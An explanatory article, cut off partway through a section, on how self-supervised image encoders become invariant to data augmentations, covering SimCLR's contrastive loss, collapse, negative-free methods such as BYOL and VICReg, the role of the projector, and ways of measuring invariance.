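# Invariance to data augmentations in self-supervised learning, and why it predicts how good an embedding is

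## What is an embedding, and what does it mean for one to be invariant?

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and that other programs then use in place of the input. The network is called the encoder, or backbone. Self-supervised learning trains an encoder on unlabelled data, using a pretext task whose correct answers come from the data itself. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) describes several such tasks, including filling in masked parts of an input and mapping two altered copies of one image to similar outputs.

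An encoder trained on pairs of altered copies learns embeddings that change little when its input is altered in the same ways, a property called invariance. Invariance tends to accompany good results on later tasks, though researchers disagree about how much it contributes to them. Training for agreement between altered copies remains the usual approach in computer vision, and *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes it as the predominant way modern self-supervised models learn.

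### A photograph of a flower

A computer represents a colour photograph of a flower, 224 pixels on each side, as a list of about 150,000 brightness values, three for each pixel. This list is a poor basis for comparing photographs, because shifting the flower a few pixels to the left changes most of the values even though the picture still shows the same flower. An encoder f turns the photograph x into a shorter list of numbers f(x), its embedding. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) uses a ResNet-50, a common image network that produces 2,048 numbers per photograph.

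The SimCLR method randomly alters each photograph before the encoder processes it. It takes a crop and stretches it back to full size, sometimes mirrors it, distorts its colours and blurs it. An augmentation is a random alteration like this that is meant to preserve the input's meaning, and each altered copy is called a view. For a photograph of a flower, one view may show three petals in a bluish pink, and another the whole bloom, mirrored and nearly grey. Two views of the same photograph form a positive pair, and training adjusts the network until positive pairs get similar outputs. Joint-embedding methods train by comparing the outputs for two views, unlike methods that reconstruct the input.

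During training, SimCLR places a small network, the projector, on top of the encoder and compares the projector's outputs, called projected embeddings. After training, the user discards the projector and keeps the encoder. Terms vary between papers. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (Jing, Vincent and colleagues, 2021) uses "embedding" for the projector's output and "representation" for the encoder's.

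A downstream task is a task that the embedding is used for after training, such as naming the species of a flower. In the standard test, called a linear probe, the experimenter freezes the encoder, computes embeddings for a set of labelled photographs and fits a linear classifier to them. For each species, the classifier computes a weighted sum of the embedding's 2,048 numbers, and it picks the species with the highest sum. Because this classifier is so simple, high accuracy means that the embedding already holds the species in a form that is easy to read out. Chen and colleagues trained a wider version of their encoder without labels on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs. It reached 95.0% accuracy on Flowers, a benchmark of flower photographs, while the same architecture trained on ImageNet with labels reached 94.2%.

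### Invariant to what, and how far

Let T be a distribution over alterations and t one alteration drawn from it, for instance a particular crop followed by a particular change of hue. An encoder f is strictly invariant to T if

f(t(x)) = f(x)

for every input x and every t that T can produce. Jeon, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Task-Aware Routing of Experts for Equivariant Representation Learning*, give this definition together with a relaxed one, f(t(x)) = f(t′(x)), which compares two views with each other and never with the original. Strict invariance always implies the relaxed kind. The converse holds if leaving the input unchanged is one of the alterations in T.

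Trained encoders satisfy these equations only approximately, so in practice, invariance means that f(t(x)) is close to f(x) for typical draws of t. The distance between two views of the flower should be judged relative to the distance between the flower and other photographs, because absolute distances depend on the scale of the embedding. Halving every number in every embedding would halve all the distances, but a linear probe could double its weights and make the same predictions.

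Calling a model invariant is incomplete without specifying which transformations it is invariant to, and of what size. An encoder might put a mirrored photo of a flower very close to the original, but put a greyscale copy far away. It might be invariant to a rotation of five degrees but not to one of ninety.

An embedding's invariance also depends on which layer it is taken from. *SEIS* (2026) introduces scores for invariance at each layer and applies them to image networks trained with and without affine augmentations (combinations of shifts, rotations, scalings and shears). Invariance rose towards the deeper layers in both cases. In a network with an encoder and a decoder, augmentation doubled the score at the bottleneck between the two, from about 0.09 to about 0.18.

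### Three properties that resemble invariance

An embedding is equivariant if it changes predictably when the input changes. Formally, f(t(x)) = φ(f(x), t), where φ is a rule that computes the new embedding from the old one and the alteration. For example, if the flower is rotated by ten degrees, the new embedding can be calculated using φ. As Jeon and colleagues point out, invariance is the special case in which φ leaves the embedding unchanged. If φ does change the embedding with rotation, the embedding still carries the flower's angle, which strict invariance removes. Jeon and colleagues warn that strict invariance can also discard colour and location, which some downstream tasks need.

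Convolutional networks slide the same small filters across the whole image, so when the flower shifts ten pixels to the right, the map of filter responses shifts with it. This is equivariance, but people often confuse it with invariance. *Learning Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) traces the common belief that these networks have built-in translation invariance to this confusion. The equivariance is often imperfect too, because many networks move their filters several pixels at a time (the "stride"), so a shift of one pixel falls between two steps.

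An architecture can guarantee an invariance before any training, but few guarantee invariance to translation. *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation* (2021) reports that, of a wide variety of convolutional networks tested, only DenseNet-121 was invariant to translation by design. All of them could learn the invariance, for example through training on ImageNet, and could lose it through further training on other data. *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), which compared networks on handwritten digits, likewise reports that augmenting the training data mattered more than the choice of architecture. Translation invariance, which people credit to architecture more often than any other invariance, therefore seems to come largely from the training data.

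An embedding's invariance also differs from the robustness of a classifier's answer. A classifier may answer "tulip" for both views of the flower even if their embeddings are far apart, as long as both fall on the tulip side of its boundary. Conversely, an embedding near the boundary can cross it with a tiny move. In *Discriminative Unsupervised Feature Learning with Exemplar Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dosovitskiy, Fischer and colleagues (2014) measured both properties because they preferred not to rely on distance alone, which doesn't account for how informative the features are. They altered 500 test images by increasing amounts and recorded how far the features moved, and separately how accurate a classifier fitted to unaltered images remained. Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish agreement between embeddings from consistency of predicted class labels, which has its own literature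 in semi-supervised learning, where a few labels are available.

### The constant encoder and collapse

An encoder that ignores its input and returns the same vector c for every photograph is perfectly invariant, since f(t(x)) = f(x) = c for every alteration t. It is also worthless, because a linear probe on its output must give every photograph the same label. On a test set divided equally among a hundred species, the probe would score 1%.

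An encoder that returns its input unchanged is at the other extreme. It keeps all the information in the photograph but is not invariant to any change in the pixels. A useful embedding has to drop nuisance variation, meaning variation that does not matter for the task, while keeping different inputs apart. Dosovitskiy and colleagues express these two requirements by saying that at least one feature should be similar for images of the same category, and at least one should differ enough between categories. In later work, alignment is the average closeness of the outputs for positive pairs, and uniformity is how evenly the outputs for different inputs spread over the available space. The constant encoder has perfect alignment but no uniformity.

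Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun noted in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping* (2006) that training only to minimise the distance between the embeddings of similar inputs will usually produce a constant function, which makes every distance zero. This failure is called complete collapse, and every joint-embedding method needs some way to prevent it.

Dimensional collapse is milder and harder to notice. The embeddings of different inputs remain distinct, but they fill only some of the available dimensions, as points in a room might all lie on one sheet of paper. Jing and colleagues found it in SimCLR, even though SimCLR pushes the outputs for different images apart. They trained the model on ImageNet for 100 epochs, collected its 128-number projected embeddings for the validation images, and computed the variance along each independent direction. A number of directions had practically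 none. The encoder's own output collapsed this way only when they trained without a projector.

*Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) still describes dimensional collapse as a frequent problem of methods such as SimCLR. The usual measure is the effective rank, a smooth count of the directions that carry the variance. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in a hundred classes, embeddings from the paper's modified SimCLR had nearly twice as many dominant directions as those from the original.

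We should expect an embedding to lose some dimensions. Jing and colleagues showed that training a simple linear network shrinks its response towards zero in input directions where augmentation adds more variation than the data themselves have. If the augmentations recolour the flower thoroughly, directions that carry only colour should disappear. But a low effective rank does not show whether the missing directions held nuisance variation or something a downstream task needed.

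### Learned invariance before 2018

The idea that agreement can replace labels goes back at least to 1992, when Becker and Hinton published *A Self-Organizing Neural Network That Discovers Surfaces in Random-Dot Stereograms*. They trained small network modules on neighbouring patches of stereo images, which were pairs of dot patterns where slight shifts between the left and right image encode depth. Each module had to produce an output that agreed with its neighbour's. The dots were random and neighbouring patches shared only depth, so the modules learned to compute depth.

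Becker and Hinton had already encountered the constant encoder. Their follow-up paper, *Learning to Make Coherent Predictions in Domains with Discontinuities*, explains that minimising only the squared difference between two modules' outputs usually makes both outputs constant. They avoided this by measuring agreement relative to how much the outputs vary from one input to the next. The pairs came from the scene itself, with no artificial alteration.

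A year or so later, Bromley, Guyon and colleagues (1994), in *Signature Verification using a "Siamese" Time Delay Neural Network*, used two copies of one network with identical weights, an arrangement that many joint-embedding methods still use. Each copy processed one signature from a pen tablet, and training pushed the two output vectors to point the same way for two genuine signatures and in opposite directions for a genuine signature and a forgery. Fixed calculations removed differences in position, slope and size before the signatures reached the network, but the network had to learn to ignore day-to-day variation in one person's signature while still detecting the differences that reveal a forgery. With the threshold set to catch 80% of forgeries, the best version accepted 95.5% of genuine signatures.

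Another version had 76 outputs, but the researchers were surprised to find that 38 of them worked equally well. They suspected that using fewer outputs made it easier for the network to map genuine and forged signatures to opposite directions. The redundancy looks like an early case of dimensional collapse.

Bromley and colleagues needed to know which signatures were genuine, but Hadsell and colleagues showed in 2006 that pairs could instead be chosen using general knowledge about what to ignore. They took images of the handwritten digits 4 and 9, added copies shifted three and six pixels left and right, and trained a network to place them all on a two-dimensional map. When they counted only images with similar pixel values as similar, the map split into five clusters, one for each position. When they also paired each digit with its own shifted copies, the map no longer separated images by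 position, and all versions of a digit landed in one small region.

In their experiment with a toy airplane, the network had to preserve differences in camera position and ignore differences in lighting. They used 972 images of the airplane, taken from 18 directions, at 9 camera heights and under 6 kinds of lighting, and paired images from adjacent camera positions regardless of lighting. The three-dimensional embeddings of images held back from training formed a rough cylinder, with the camera's direction running around it and its height running along it. Lighting had no visible effect on where an image fell. Locally linear embedding, an older technique, still arranged the images by lighting when given the same pairs.

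In 2014, Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained a network called Exemplar-CNN without labels. They cut small patches from unlabelled photographs and made a hundred or more altered versions of each by shifting, scaling and rotating it and changing its contrast and colour. They trained the network to recognise which patch each version came from, as if every patch were its own class. This made the network invariant to the alterations, and having to tell different patches apart kept it from giving every image the same embedding. On STL-10, a ten-class image benchmark, a linear classifier on the resulting features reached 74.2%, against 64.5% for the best earlier unsupervised method in their comparison.

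The method had two limits. In tests with a small network, accuracy stopped rising at around 8,000 patches and sometimes fell beyond that, because a larger sample contained patches too alike to tell apart. The paper also cautioned that a network trained to ignore colour could not be expected to do well at distinguishing black panthers from pumas. Chen and colleagues cite both this work and that of Becker and Hinton as forerunners of SimCLR, and remark that almost every component of SimCLR had appeared in earlier work.

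## How does training on augmented pairs produce invariance?

A joint-embedding method adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows when the network's outputs for two views of one photograph differ. After training on many photographs and random alterations, the outputs depend much less on the alterations than they did at the start. To prevent collapse, SimCLR also compares each photograph with the others in its batch.

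### One training step in SimCLR

In their default setting, Chen and colleagues start each step with a batch of 4,096 unlabelled photographs. The program makes two views of each photograph, 8,192 in all, choosing the alterations for each view independently. For each view, it takes a random crop covering between 8% and 100% of the area and stretches it to a fixed size. It mirrors the crop half the time, shifts its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue 80% of the time, turns it grey 20% of the time and blurs it half the time.

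The encoder f turns each view into an embedding h of 2,048 numbers, and the projector g turns h into a projected embedding z of 128 numbers. The program compares the projected embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Each view has one positive partner, the other view of the same photograph. The remaining 8,190 views in the batch are its negatives.

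The program computes the loss from these similarities, then calculates how a small change in each weight of f and g would affect it. It moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and goes on to the next batch.

### The InfoNCE loss

SimCLR uses a version of a loss called InfoNCE. For a view i and its partner j, the loss is

ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(s(i, j)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k)/τ) ]

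where s is the cosine similarity and the sum runs over every view k in the batch except i itself. The temperature τ is a positive constant that the experimenter chooses. The fraction works like the probability of picking the right partner from all the candidates. When the partner is far more similar than any negative, the fraction is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0.

Suppose a view of the flower has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner, and the batch contains only two negatives, with similarities of 0.2 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, the three exponentials are 6.05, 1.49 and 1.22. The fraction is 6.05/8.76, or 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the view's similarity to its partner were 0.5 instead, the first exponential would be 2.72, the fraction would be 0.50 and the loss would be 0.69.

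Training can lower the loss by moving the partner closer or by moving the negatives away. Starting from the similarities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, raising the partner's similarity by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.006. Reducing the nearer negative's similarity by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.003, and the same change to the farther negative lowers it slightly less. The temperature controls how much harder the loss pushes away the nearer negative than the farther one. At a temperature of 0.5 it pushes the nearer one 1.2 times as hard, and at 0.1 it pushes 2.7 times as hard.

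This weighting seems to matter. Chen and colleagues also tried a margin loss, which does not weight negatives by how similar they are. A linear probe on the resulting embeddings reached 50.9% accuracy on ImageNet, or 57.5% when they selected harder negatives by a separate rule, compared with 63.9% for their own loss. When they varied the temperature, probe accuracy was highest at 0.1, where it reached 64.4%. Lowering the temperature to 0.05 made the network better at matching views, picking the right partner 90.5% of the time instead of 87.8%, but made its embeddings worse, with probe accuracy falling to 59.7%.

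Some researchers leave the partner out of the sum in the denominator. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2025) does this and cites two earlier papers in which the change consistently improved performance. The modified loss still pulls partners together and pushes negatives apart.

### Alignment and uniformity

The logarithm of a fraction is a difference, so the loss splits into two parts:

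ℓ(i, j) = −s(i, j)/τ + log Σₖ exp(s(i, k)/τ)

For the flower this gives −1.80 + 2.17 = 0.37. The first part falls as the two views of the flower move together, and the second falls as the flower moves away from other photographs. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, turned this observation into two measures. They apply to a network f whose outputs all have length 1, so in SimCLR f stands for the encoder and projector together, with the output rescaled:

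L_align = E ‖f(x) − f(y)‖^α, averaged over positive pairs (x, y)

L_uniform = log E exp(−t ‖f(x) − f(y)‖²), averaged over x and y drawn independently from the data

Here α and t are positive constants, and a lower loss is better on both measures. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity. With α = 2, the flower's positive pair therefore has an alignment loss of 0.2. Its two negatives are at squared distances of 1.6 and 1.8, so with t = 2 the uniformity loss is about −3.4. The constant encoder scores 0 on both, which is the best possible alignment loss and the worst possible uniformity loss.

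With α = 2, the alignment loss is twice the variance of the output across alterations of one photograph, averaged over photographs. This is because the average squared distance between two independent draws of any random quantity is twice its variance. If the loss reaches zero, then f(t(x)) = f(t′(x)) for practically every pair of alterations that training can draw, which is the relaxed form of invariance.

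Wang and Isola proved that the contrastive loss optimises both properties when there are many negatives. As their number M grows, the loss minus log M approaches

−(1/τ) E[f(x)·f(y)] + E_x log E_x⁻ exp(f(x⁻)·f(x)/τ)

where x and y are a positive pair and x⁻ is a negative. The first term reaches its minimum only under perfect alignment. If the network can spread its outputs perfectly evenly over the sphere, only such an even spread minimises the second. The distance from this limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√M.

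With a finite training set, no network can achieve both perfect alignment and perfect uniformity. Perfect alignment would place all views of a photograph at a single point, so a million photographs would occupy at most a million points, and a finite set of points cannot cover a sphere evenly. The theorem therefore describes two goals that training has to balance.

Experiments support this account. Wang and Isola trained a network to place small CIFAR-10 photographs on a circle. The contrastive loss spread the photographs more evenly than random weights or training with labels did, while keeping positive pairs close. Networks they trained on the alignment and uniformity losses alone performed similarly to or better than contrastively trained ones on downstream tasks, so the two properties seem to capture most of what makes the contrastive loss useful.

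### Preventing collapse without negatives

SimCLR works best with large batches because each batch supplies its negatives. Chen and colleagues trained it for 100 passes through ImageNet and got 57.5% accuracy with batches of 256 and 64.6% with batches of 4,096. A different rule for setting the learning rate narrowed the gap, giving 62.8% and 64.5%. Several later methods use no negatives.

Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, introduced BYOL, which uses two copies of the network. Training adjusts the weights θ of one copy. The other copy, the target network, follows slowly. After each step its weights ξ become

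ξ ← mξ + (1 − m)θ

with m close to 1, for example 0.99. The trained copy processes one view of the flower and the target network processes the other. A further small network, the predictor, takes the trained copy's projected embedding and tries to predict the target's. The loss is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity between the prediction and the target.

A constant output would make this loss zero, so it is surprising that BYOL doesn't collapse. BYOL came from an experiment with a target network with fixed random weights. A linear probe on the random network reached 1.4% accuracy on ImageNet, but a probe on an encoder trained to predict the random network's outputs reached 18.8%. Since the encoder had learned a better representation than its target's, Grill and colleagues updated the target throughout training, using a moving average of the encoder's weights. With m = 0.99, probe accuracy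 reached 72.5%.

Grill and colleagues' hypothesis centres on the predictor. If it always makes the best prediction its input allows, discarding information from that input can never improve the prediction, so training does not push the trained copy to become constant. The target later takes on whatever new information the trained copy has picked up. Grill and colleagues acknowledge that collapsed solutions still exist, but their tests show that BYOL depends on both the predictor and a target that lags behind the trained copy. Accuracy fell to 0.2% without the predictor and to 0.3% when the target was set equal to the trained copy at every step.

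The slow target can be replaced, however. When Grill and colleagues removed it and made the predictor learn faster, accuracy still reached 66.5%. *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (2020) reports 67.7% for SimSiam, a similar method with no slow-moving copy. SimSiam uses a predictor and a "stop-gradient", which treats one of the two outputs as a fixed target when computing the weight changes. Without the stop-gradient, the loss quickly reached its lowest possible value, the outputs became constant and accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance for ImageNet's thousand classes. BYOL and SimSiam share a good predictor and an update that moves only one side of each pair. Grill and colleagues suggest that the slow target may help mainly by giving the predictor time to keep up.

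DINO, introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), has a slow-moving copy but no predictor. The trained network is called the student and the slow-moving copy is called the teacher. Each turns a view into a probability distribution over a fixed number of unlabeled categories, and the student learns to match the teacher's distribution for a different view of the same photograph. The student receives both small and large crops, while the teacher receives only large ones, so the student has to match the teacher's output for most of a flower even when its own crop shows a single petal.

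The student and teacher could collapse by putting every photograph in one category, or by spreading every photograph evenly over all of them. DINO counters both with two operations on the teacher's output. Centring subtracts a running average of past outputs, which stops one category from dominating but on its own pushes the output towards the even spread. Sharpening makes each distribution more peaked, which has the opposite effect. Caron and colleagues found that using both was enough to prevent collapse as long as the teacher's weights changed slowly. Freezing the teacher for a whole pass through the data also worked, but copying the student's weights at every step did not.

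Barlow Twins and VICReg use no teacher at all. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) notes that their architecture is similar to SimCLR's. The main difference is in the loss, which sets conditions on the statistics of the outputs across a batch. In *Barlow Twins* (2021), Zbontar, Jing and colleagues define C(i, j) as the correlation, across the batch, between output number i for the first views and output number j for the second views. Their loss is

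Σᵢ (1 − C(i, i))² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ C(i, j)²

The first term is zero when each output number correlates perfectly between the two views. A constant cannot correlate with anything, so this term excludes complete collapse, but it would allow all 8,192 outputs to be copies of each other. The second term prevents this by penalising correlations between different outputs. In shorter training runs by Zbontar and colleagues, a linear probe reached 71.4% accuracy on ImageNet with both terms, 57.3% without the second, and 0.1% without the first.

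VICReg separates the conditions into three terms, which *Radial-VCReg* (2026) writes out as follows for N photographs and d output numbers:

- invariance: s = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − z′ᵢ‖²
- variance: v = (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − √(Var(zʲ) + ε))
- covariance: c = (1/d) Σᵢ≠ⱼ C(i, j)²

Here zᵢ and z′ᵢ are the outputs for the two views of photograph i, zʲ contains the jth number from each output in the batch, and C is now the covariance matrix of the outputs. The total loss is a weighted sum, with the variance and covariance terms computed separately for each set of views. As *VICRegL* (2022) explains, the variance term keeps each number in the output varying across the batch, and the covariance term removes correlations between different numbers.

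Two bad encoders show why the method needs all three terms. A constant encoder has zero invariance loss and zero covariance loss, but its variance loss for each set of views is 0.99 with ε = 0.0001, as in the *VICReg* (2021) code, which is the highest value it can take. An encoder whose outputs are all copies of one number with a variance of 1 satisfies the variance term and could satisfy the invariance term, but its covariance loss is d − 1.

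### Why cropping alone leaves a shortcut

All these methods make the network ignore only the variation that the augmentations introduce, so the choice of augmentations determines what it learns. Zhang and colleagues prove this by constructing positive pairs for which a network can achieve perfect alignment and uniformity, yet a classifier using its embeddings does no better than guessing.

Two crops of a photograph of a red tulip on grass will usually contain similar mixtures of red and green, while a photograph of a beach has a different mixture. Chen and colleagues plotted colour histograms, which count the pixels at each intensity regardless of position, for several crops of two photographs. They found that the histograms alone were enough to tell the photographs apart. With crops as the only augmentation, a network could match views by their colours and learn little about petals or leaves.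 Changing the colours of each view independently removes this shortcut.

Chen and colleagues tested augmentations singly and in pairs. They cropped each photograph the same way for both views and applied the augmentations under study to only one view. This lowers accuracy overall, but it let them separate the effects of those augmentations from that of cropping. No single augmentation gave good embeddings, even though the network could match views almost perfectly. Combining two made matching harder and the embeddings much better, and the combination of random cropping and colour distortion stood out.

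In the ordinary setup, increasing the colour distortion from an eighth of full strength to full strength raised SimCLR's accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%, and adding blur raised it to 64.5%. The same increase in colour distortion lowered the accuracy of a network trained with labels from 77.0% to 75.7%. Training with labels already encourages a network to use shapes if colours do not predict the label, so there is less need for an augmentation that removes the colour shortcut.

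Grill and colleagues found that using crops alone, without the other augmentations, lowered SimCLR's accuracy from 67.9% to 40.3% and BYOL's from 72.5% to 59.4%. Morningstar, Bijamov and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap for SimCLR in *Augmentations vs Algorithms*, with 43.6% accuracy for crops alone and 65.4% with colour changes added.

Grill and colleagues suspected that BYOL is more robust than SimCLR to the removal of augmentations partly because it has no negatives. In SimCLR, a network that has learned the colour histogram can already tell most photographs apart, so it gains little from learning anything else. In BYOL, the trained copy still has to predict everything in the target's output, including features unrelated to colour. But Zbontar and colleagues found that Barlow Twins, which also has no negatives, is about as sensitive as SimCLR to the removal of augmentations. Having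 no negatives is therefore not enough to make a method robust, and BYOL's use of a target to predict is a more likely reason.

Shortcuts can also come from outside the image. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network using their mean and spread across a batch. When Chen and colleagues divided a batch among several processors, both views of a photograph were on the same processor and were rescaled with the same statistics. The network could use these shared statistics to match the views without learning anything about the picture, so the researchers computed the statistics across all processors instead.

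### What the projector absorbs

Strong colour distortion stops the network from using the shortcut but also trains it to ignore colour, even though colour helps to identify many flowers. The encoder still keeps much of the colour information because the loss acts on the projector's output. Chen and colleagues found that a linear probe was over 10 percentage points more accurate on the encoder's embeddings than on the projected embeddings. They also found that accuracy was about 3 points lower with a linear projector than with a nonlinear one, and more than 10 points lower with no projector.

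One proposal is that the projector removes information such as colour and orientation, so the encoder doesn't have to. Suppose the encoder produces two numbers for a flower, one for the shape of its petals and one for their colour, and recolouring the photograph changes only the second. A projector that multiplies the second number by zero gives the same output for both versions of the photograph. The colour number then has no effect on the loss, so training doesn't make the encoder discard it. Without a projector, the encoder would have to drop the colour to make the two outputs agree.

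*The Geometry of Projection Heads* (Chaudhry, 2026) analyses the general case. If a linear projector multiplies embeddings by a matrix W, the similarity of two outputs is hᵢᵀ(WᵀW)hⱼ, apart from the rescaling to length 1, so directions that W sends to zero don't affect it. A nonlinear projector can remove different directions for different inputs, which helps when recolouring moves the embedding along a curve. A perfectly colour-invariant encoder would do badly at some tasks, such as Chaudhry's example of sorting cats into breeds by coat colour.

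To test their explanation, Chen and colleagues added rotations, noise and a Sobel edge-detecting filter to the training augmentations. After training, they fitted small classifiers to predict which alteration an image had undergone, using either the encoder's embedding or the projected embedding. Both embeddings had 2,048 numbers in this test, so size could not explain a difference in accuracy.

| What the classifier predicts | Guessing | From the encoder's embedding | From the projected embedding |
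|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Which of four rotations | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
| Original or noisy | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| Original or Sobel-filtered | 50% | 96.6% | 56.3% |

The projector removed nearly all information about rotation and most information about noise and filtering. Greyscale remained easy to detect, so the projector's output was not fully invariant. The encoder's embedding was far from strictly invariant, since a small classifier could almost always tell from it whether an image was noisy.

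The projected embedding therefore carries less information about the alterations than the encoder's output, and is also less useful. In *Guillotine Regularization*, Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) call this "a little vexing", because one would expect the layer trained for invariance to work best. They fitted linear probes to successive layers of networks trained with several methods. On ImageNet, probes on the encoder's output were up to 30 percentage points more accurate than probes on the projector's last layer.

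The projected embedding may do worse on downstream tasks than the embedding before the projector because the training task differs from those tasks. To test this, researchers trained SimCLR on pairs of different photographs from the same ImageNet class, so that the training task matched the classification task. The projected embedding then became the better one for classifying ImageNet. In another version, they paired each photograph with one that an earlier self-supervised model had placed close to it. This used no labels and narrowed the gap between the two embeddings on several tasks. The results suggest that strong invariance is harmful only when it removes information the task needs. If positive pairs share only their class, the layer with the strongest invariance is the best one for predicting the class.

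This is consistent with pictures that Bordes and colleagues produced with a generative model from the embedding of a golden retriever at different layers. With ordinary augmentations, pictures made from the encoder's output showed the same breed, but pictures made from the last projector layers no longer did. When positive pairs came from the same class, pictures made from every layer showed the breed.

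The best layer also depends on the downstream task. In SimCLR, the encoder's output was best for ImageNet, but the first layer of the projector was best for EuroSAT (satellite images) and CLEVR (artificial scenes). That layer was also best for ImageNet when the probe had only 1% of the labels. In another experiment, Bordes and colleagues rendered three-dimensional objects under a coloured lamp. An object's rotation was easiest to read from the fourth block of the encoder, and the lamp's hue from the third. They recommend testing several layers instead of always discarding the whole projector.

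The projector may also help by protecting the encoder from dimensional collapse. In *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), Manna, Mandal and colleagues confirmed Jing and colleagues' finding that SimCLR's encoder collapses without a projector. They argue that most of the collapse happens in whichever layer feeds the loss function. With a projector, the user discards that layer after training. When they added a penalty on the weights of the projector's last layer alone, accuracy on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet rose by more than one percentage point.

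The two explanations overlap, because an output that ignores colour must also lose the directions that carried only colour. *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics* (2026) likewise treats the projector's lower rank as consistent with its specialisation in invariance. But the projector does not always protect the encoder from collapse. Demirel, Dominé and colleagues found in *λ-JEPA* (2026) that, with VICReg and two newer methods, the encoder's embeddings can have a lower effective rank than the projected ones, and that positive pairs remain closely aligned in both.

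## Which invariances do trained models acquire, and which tasks gain from them?

The list of training augmentations is not enough to determine how invariant an encoder is, because the projector produces some of the invariance that the training loss rewards. Researchers therefore measure the trained encoder's invariance to each kind of alteration separately. They have also trained otherwise identical encoders with different augmentations to find out which downstream tasks improve and which get worse.

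### Measuring invariance

A common measure is the average cosine similarity between the embedding of a photograph and the embeddings of its altered copies:

S(T) = E cos(f(x), f(t(x)))

The average is over photographs x and over alterations t drawn from T. A score of 1 means the alterations never change the embedding's direction. A score just below 1 can be weak evidence of invariance, because the embeddings of unrelated photographs may be almost as similar.

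Suppose an encoder produces three numbers per photograph, and the average embedding over a large collection is (10, 0, 0). A flower has the embedding (10, 1, 0), a grey copy of it has (10, 0, 1), and a beach has (10, 0, −1). The flower's cosine similarity is 100/101, or 0.99, with both its grey copy and the beach, so the high similarity between the flower and its grey copy isn't evidence of invariance. All three vectors point in nearly the same direction because they share a large first number, which is unrelated to what is in the picture. If we subtract the average embedding first, the similarity between the flower and its grey copy falls to 0.

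Another remedy is to divide by the similarity between unrelated inputs. Here that gives 0.99/0.99 = 1, which means the grey copy is no closer to the flower than the beach is. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) divides by a random baseline this way and reports that networks trained on three-dimensional shapes became more invariant to rotation as the number of rotated copies grew.

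The same correction works for distances. *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi, 2024) divides the average distance between two views of an object by the average distance between two random images. A score of 0 means full invariance, and a score of 1 means the alteration moves the embedding as far as swapping in a random image would. *PICA-WAM* (2026), which studies models that control robots, instead divides by the distance between two moments in the same episode. Such moments usually look much more alike than two random images, so the same shift produces a higher score.

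Plain distances have a further weakness, which is that the directions with the largest numbers dominate them. The Mahalanobis distance measures each change against the usual spread of the embeddings in that direction:

d(x, t) = √[ (f(x) − f(t(x))) Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − f(t(x)))ᵀ ]

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. Suppose the first number in an embedding has a standard deviation of 10 across photographs, the second has one of 0.1, and the two are uncorrelated. Turning the flower grey moves the first number by 1 and the second by 0.2. The Euclidean distance is 1.02, nearly all of it from the first number. In units of standard deviation, the changes are 0.1 and 2, so the Mahalanobis distance is 2.0, nearly all of it from the second number.

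*Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales, 2021) uses this Mahalanobis distance and a cosine similarity computed after subtracting the average embedding and rescaling by the same covariance. In an embedding of 2,048 numbers, two unrelated photographs should be about √(2 × 2,048) = 64 apart in Mahalanobis distance, which gives a reference point for the paper's results. But rescaling gives directions in which the embeddings hardly vary as much weight as the direction in which they vary most, so noise in the low-variance directions can make an encoder look less invariant than it is for practical purposes.

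Another kind of test measures how well a regression can predict the altered property from the embedding. The usual score is R², the share of the property's variance that the regression explains. If R² for hue is near 0, the embedding holds little usable information about hue. *EquiCaps* (2025) tests encoders this way for rotation, translation and hue. The two kinds of test can give different results, because a regression can amplify a difference that is small compared with the distance between the embeddings of different photographs.

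All these scores depend on the alterations used to compute them. *Evaluating the Representation Space of Diffusion Models via Self-Supervised Principles* (2026) found that trends in image generators' invariance scores were consistent when the test included crops, flips and colour changes, but less stable with crops alone. An invariance score also doesn't determine how well a model does its task. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) added extra numbers to an embedding without changing the model's predictions. On STL-10, this reduced the embedding's invariance to both colour changes and crops by 0.23 on the paper's scale.

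### Occlusion and viewpoint

*Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Purushwalkam and Gupta, 2020) was among the first papers to measure which invariances contrastive training produces. It compared two contrastive encoders, MoCo-v2 and PIRL, with a supervised encoder, all trained on ImageNet. MoCo-v2 works much like SimCLR but takes its negatives from a queue of outputs from earlier batches. PIRL cuts each crop into a three-by-three grid.

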